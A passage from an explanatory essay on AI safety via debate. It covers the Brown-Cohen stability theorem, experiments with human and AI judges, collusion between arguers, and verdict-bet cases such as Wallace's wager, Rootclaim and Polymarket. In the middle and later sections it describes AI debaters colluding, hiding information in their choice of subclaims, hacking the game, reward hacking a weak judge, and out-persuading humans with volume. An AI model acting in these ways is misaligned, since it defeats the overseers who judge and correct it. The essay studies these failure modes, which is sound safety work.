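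Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Before the last level, Alice bets that Bob will contradict himself. If he gave the program a 5% chance of working but now gives probabilities that imply 60%, she can profit from having said that 5% was too low. If he lies consistently, the human ruling at the end exposes him. Bob might try to avoid being caught by moving a little towards the truth at each level, so the rewards grow as the debate goes on, and an honest Alice wins more when she finally catches him than she lost earlier.

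### What the theorem needs

The rewards have to grow faster when small errors in the subclaims can add up to a large error in the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

Suppose a claim rests on three true subclaims. If it needs all three, *ρ* is 3, because errors could fall on different subclaims at different times, and any one error is fatal to the claim. If any two are enough, *ρ* is only 1.5. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With ten levels, that is about 58 if any two subclaims are enough and 59,049 if all three are needed, which is no better than picking a branch at random at each level to find the flaw.

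Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect scientific evidence to be fairly stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A closer balance is less stable. If Alice's figures were nearer the truth on 55% of the plots of land, the same calculation would give a *ρ* of 11 for the claim that hers were better on most plots.

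The main theorem gives two bounds on Alice's reward, where *d* is the number of levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim she might have to defend and her breakdown is *ρ*-stable, she can expect at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever strategy Bob uses. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to at most 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error *η*. Under these conditions, Alice earns the most by answering correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when Alice uses her best strategy and Bob uses his best reply to it, she answers nearly every question correctly.

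The second part holds even when Alice's breakdown is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can settle. Bob gives them low probabilities, and Alice can't show which of those probabilities are wrong. But he can do the same to a correct argument that depends on every step in a long chain. The rules let such arguments fail to avoid accepting false ones, so an honest Alice needs a more robust case for the same conclusion. For mathematics, where a single gap ruins a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof and using probabilities only for less exact claims.

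The theorem limits Bob's computing, but the limit can be very high. It includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for a dozen studies considered together. The limit also grows with 1/*η*², and *η* must be smaller than the reward for honesty, which shrinks with every level. These are upper limits, and a real Bob may need much less.

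The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob. It builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction uses true answers that would take too long to compute. This shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him some other way. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still rule for the wrong side in a particular debate.

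In their June 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the main theorem failed under that definition. The July 2026 version limits each subclaim's own probability instead.

### Bob's probabilities as prices

Alice's reward equals the profit on one of Hanson's coupons. If Bob gives a subclaim 90% and she says that is too low, she has in effect paid 90 cents for a coupon that pays $1 if the subclaim is true. If she says it is too high, she has in effect sold him that coupon for 90 cents. Bob acts like Hanson's automated market maker, except that at every level before the last, the coupon's payoff depends on the prices he quotes next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite no work on betting markets, so the resemblance is not evidence that they drew on Hanson.

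These rules avoid several problems with betting odds. Bob must quote a price, even though a sensible person might decline to bet against someone better informed. The rules fix the size of every trade, so Alice can't use her wealth to move the price. Bob also gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so he can say that each of ten parts probably works and that one of them must be faulty.

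The judge also doesn't have to rely on the probabilities as Judy does in the 2014 scheme. They help determine the training reward, but nobody has to treat them as the answer. Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't gain by correcting them, even if they don't reveal where the flaw is.

### Tests and criticism in 2026

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play the two roles, using questions about long reading passages. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Bob learned from the correct answers after every round of debates, and Alice learned from her rewards once every five rounds. This schedule follows the theoretical recommendation to let Bob adapt to Alice.

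Neither role improved reliably. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models did no better. In one sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the rules reward and what this kind of training can learn, and argue that model size isn't the whole explanation. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days, and limits on computing kept the debates shallow. An Alice who can't break a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so her failure doesn't contradict it, but it does show that good incentives aren't enough to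 get training started. Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws, so they leave for later work the question of whether Bob's probabilities protect him from obfuscated arguments in practice. They suggest training him on well-formed subclaims first and letting Alice adapt only once his estimates are reliable.

A different criticism applies even if the honest side always wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) suggests that agents could disclose information they shouldn't even while following the rules and answering honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worry that a debater could hide information in its choice of subclaims. Alice can often break down a claim in several correct ways, and the rewards give her no reason to prefer the harmless ones.

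## Can the judge's verdict be trusted?

However far Alice and Bob narrow their dispute, a judge has to rule on what is left. In refereed computation the judge is a machine that can't be persuaded to give the wrong answer. When the judge is human, a verdict bet pays whoever persuades her, so it rewards truth only to the extent that her rulings are correct.

Suppose Alice always argues for the true answer to a yes-or-no question and bets $100 at even odds on each verdict. If Judy rules correctly 90% of the time, Alice gains $80 a bet on average. At 60% she gains $20, which Judy's fee could easily use up. At 45% she loses $10 a bet, and Bob can profit by arguing for falsehoods. Honest arguers would eventually run out of money or attention points, leaving people like Bob to set the odds.

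### Reasons to accept a ruling

Hanson's main defence is that people already defer to what they think they would believe after study, which is why they take expert advice. He adds that any system of rewards needs someone to decide what counts as good work. Peer review relies on the averaged opinions of anonymous experts, and many people think it works better in the hard sciences than elsewhere. A question that is hard to settle for a bet is therefore probably hard to referee too. This is a fair reply to a defender of peer review, but Judy could instead leave the question open.

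Christiano argues that a small question is easier to judge than a large one. Judy may have no idea whether a higher minimum wage is good policy, but she can probably tell whether a study counted part-time workers. How much this helps depends on how many small rulings she has to combine. If her conclusion needs ten of them, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

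### Biased and bribed judges

Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who already believes Alice's false opening statement may reject anything Bob says against it. They suggest taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or asking judges what is known rather than what they believe. They would also ask for the judge's opinion after each statement, because the debate has not settled the question if she is still changing sides at the end.

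A majority vote helps only if the judges are better than chance and make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each correct 60% of the time, their majority verdict is correct about 65% of the time. If each is correct only 45% of the time, because most people start with the same misconception, the majority verdict is correct about 43% of the time.

To prevent bribery, Hanson proposes juries of people who have never had a stake in the question, drawn at random from a large population and deliberating in public. Judges could also post large bonds, payable to anyone who exposes corruption, as well as betting in an appeals market that their verdict will stand. Bribery matters less in the 2014 scheme if Judy wants the answer for her own use, because she would be cheating herself by taking a bribe. It matters again if she is an employee judging for a company or the public.

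### When both arguers prefer the same mistake

The LessWrong user cousin_it thought the 2014 scheme worked best for yes-or-no questions. On more complicated questions, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, which cousin_it found especially frightening if they were AI systems. Judy would then need a way to check a malicious expert's work, which a procedure for choosing between two experts does not provide.

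Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth. He conceded that asking a yes-or-no question does not protect Judy if both experts want her to believe "yes". He wrote that the scheme generally relies on a certain share of experts wanting to defend the truth for its own sake.

Alice and Bob can collude because they care about more than the bet. Suppose each will earn $10,000 if Judy accepts a false claim about wages. Alice offers 95% on it, Bob offers 5%, and the market clears. Judy sees a confident consensus and never hears the case. Neither wants to risk the $10,000 to win a few hundred dollars from the other.

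A third expert could expose a false consensus if the rules let her bet. Suppose a hearing costs $50 and Carol thinks she has an 80% chance of persuading Judy that the claim is false. If Carol offers to stake 15% of the prize and Alice has offered 95%, their stakes on a $500 prize total $550, enough to cover both the prize and the hearing. Carol puts in $75 and, by her own estimate, expects to get back $400 on average. Alice has to put in $475 or lower her offer, and either way Judy learns that the consensus was not real.

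The number of experts matters, as well as the share who care about the truth. If one expert in ten wants to argue for the truth, two experts chosen at random include at least one who does 19% of the time, and twenty do so 88% of the time. Twenty copies of the same AI system would not help in this way, because they would probably all have the same goal.

The training reward in debate is zero-sum, which removes some of the temptation to collude. If Alice and Bob both support a lie and each wins half the time, either can do better by exposing it, provided the judge will understand. They can't both gain by trading wins over several debates, because Alice loses exactly what Bob gains each time she lets him win. Irving and colleagues point out that an equilibrium of the repeated game therefore offers no advantage over treating each debate separately.

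This argument covers only the reward. Irving and colleagues recognise that an agent capable of hacking the software could let both sides win forever, so the game would no longer be zero-sum. They hope the other agent would report the attempt. They also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though perhaps hard to prove to a human. Two copies of one model might also share a goal outside the game, as Alice and Bob do when each stands to earn $10,000. Training discourages such cooperation only if the agents respond more strongly to the reward than to the shared goal.

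### Alfred Russel Wallace and the flat earth

In January 1870, John Hampden, who believed the earth was flat, offered to bet up to £500 that nobody could show a curve in the surface of a canal, river or lake. Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist and former surveyor who had reached the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted. Each man deposited £500 with John Henry Walsh, the editor of a sporting newspaper.

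They used a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal in eastern England. Wallace put a telescope on a bridge at one end, a marker at the same height above the water on a bridge at the other end, and a disc at that height on a pole halfway between them. If the water were flat, all three would line up. On a round earth, the disc should stand about six feet above the line from the telescope to the marker, or about five feet after allowing for the bending of light in the air.

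Through the telescope, the disc appeared well above the far marker. The two men's referees agreed on sketches of the view but not on what it meant. Hampden's referee, who had written in favour of a flat earth, thought the view proved that the water was flat. Walsh, who had the final decision, ruled for Wallace and paid him.

Hampden had asked for his deposit back before Walsh paid it out. In 1876 a court found that the wager was not legally binding and that Hampden could recover his £500. He also spent years attacking Wallace in letters and pamphlets, and went to prison for it. Wallace lost several hundred pounds overall.

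This dispute depended on a single observation, and the judge got it right. But one referee could still look at the decisive evidence and draw the opposite conclusion, so a narrow question does not protect Judy from the same mistake if she shares his commitment. The equal stakes showed only that both men were willing to risk a large sum, not which of them was right. The case is also easy because anyone with a telescope could repeat the test, so it can't show how a judge would manage with a question about wages.

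### The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a company that uses probability calculations to answer disputed questions. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to stake $100,000 on a debate about it. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, matched the stake. They agreed on two judges with scientific training.

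The debate took about fifteen hours over three video sessions. In early 2024 both judges ruled for a natural origin and explained their decisions in writing, and Miller won the money. Rootclaim kept its conclusion, complaining that live debate favours a speaker with a quick memory and that the judges had handled the probabilities badly.

The argument never narrowed to one point. The judges had to consider why so many early cases clustered around a seafood market, whether an unusual feature of the virus's genome suggested engineering, and how surprising it was that the outbreak began in a city with a coronavirus laboratory. Answering any one of these questions would have changed how much weight the others carried, but it would not have settled where the virus came from.

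The case shows that two people will sometimes stake enough to pay for a long hearing. If Wilf and Miller had each offered 51% for the $200,000 prize, a judge in Christiano's scheme would have kept $4,000, or about $270 for each hour of debate. The case can't show whether the judges were right, because there is no agreed answer to check theirs against. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both heard the same two speakers. If Miller won partly by being better prepared, that would have influenced both judges.

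### When token holders decide what happened

On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events using cryptocurrency, most outcomes are obvious and nobody disputes them. Someone proposes the result and posts a bond, typically $750, and anyone who disagrees has about two hours to post a matching bond. The first dispute usually leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, the token of a separate project that settles such disputes. Voters earn a reward for siding with the majority and lose a small part of their holding if they don't.

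A bond of this size does little to discourage disputes when the stakes are high. A trader who will gain $100,000 if the result changes can justify risking $750 on less than a 1% chance of success. The voters' reward also works like a bet on the verdict, since each voter does best by predicting what the others will decide. Voting for the truth is therefore the best strategy only if voters expect each other to do the same.

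In March 2025, the holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had signed nothing. Traders had put about $7 million into the market. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes, and so needed only a third of the remaining votes for a majority. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds.

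Other disputes were about what a word meant. In the summer of 2025, people traded more than $200 million in a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called it a suit, but the token holders eventually decided it wasn't one. In January 2026, Polymarket said that the American raid that captured Venezuela's president did not by itself count as an invasion, which angered traders who had bet on one.

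These markets were about events, and everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing, but they became verdict bets when their wording was open to dispute. The minerals vote shows how voting power may become part of the contest when people can buy it. But these cases attracted attention, so they can't show how often such votes go wrong. They are also a poor guide to Judy, who has no tokens to protect and doesn't need to guess what other judges think.

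### What debate does for human judges

Experiments with known answers allow a more direct test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges heard a single AI adviser argue for one of the statements, an arrangement called consultancy.

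The table gives some of the results. The AI judges in it had no beliefs implanted beforehand.

| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
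| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People clearly improved on their first answers, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. At that rate, Alice would earn an average of about $15 on each $100 bet on the truth, before paying Judy. Carro and colleagues found that people were right in 75% of the judgements they rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, but these confident judgements made up little more than a quarter of the total. Judy could act on the verdicts she feels sure of and leave the rest open.

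Voting helped, but discussion among the human judges after the debate added nothing. Discussion among copies of one AI model could do harm. In panels of three, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. For panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

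Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can gain from style alone. They generated debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or rely on whatever the judge had heard first. Across 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

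If a dishonest arguer could gain that much in the previous experiment, the judges' accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%, and Alice could no longer make money by being honest. But the tasks were too different to combine the figures with any confidence. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. More importantly, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or the padding, as debate relies on an opponent to do. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to these tricks when the opponent ignores them, but it didn't test how much a good reply would help.

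### When the judge is a weaker AI system

In most training debates, a model would have to stand in for the human judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about short stories that the judge could read only in quotations. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

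Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. These differences may explain when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to be sure.

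Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that experiment. Arnesen and colleagues found that a judge who saw separate speeches for both answers did nearly as well as one who saw the speakers respond to each other. Much of the benefit seems to come from hearing one independent objection, so these results are weak evidence that the long chains of replies required for narrowing would help the judge.

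Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because a model can discover the judge's mistakes by trial and error and repeat whatever works. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this on mathematics problems, using a small, fixed Gemini model as the judge. When a stronger model was trained only to satisfy the judge, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The verdict bet failed because the model was rewarded more and more for errors that the judge couldn't see.

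They then added a critic, Bob, who received whatever share of the reward Alice did not. The judge remained accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because people who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

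The constant-sum reward did not achieve this alone. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, including those Alice had solved correctly. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them, and they recognise that a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

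### Arguers who are more persuasive than any human

The judge is worse off if the arguers are much more persuasive than the people she is used to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

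The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

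Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

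These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, and the policy questions had no right answer to score against. The conversations show what Judy would face if Bob were absent, outmatched or on Alice's side. If Bob were as capable as Alice, his skill might cancel out hers, or he might use it to find her mistakes.

Most of the effect had also faded five to ten months later. The AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was too small to detect. If a bet on the verdict paid out at the end of a hearing, Judy would be deciding it when the persuasion is strongest. Hanson's judges would be less exposed to it because they rule years after most of the arguments.

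Christiano's scheme might also make it risky to assert many claims, because an opponent can turn any of them into a bet. Alice would have to be ready to back all 37 of hers. But Bob also risks points with each challenge, and he has a limited number. If he contests five false claims and lets the others pass, Judy will rely on the rest in the larger argument without having examined them.
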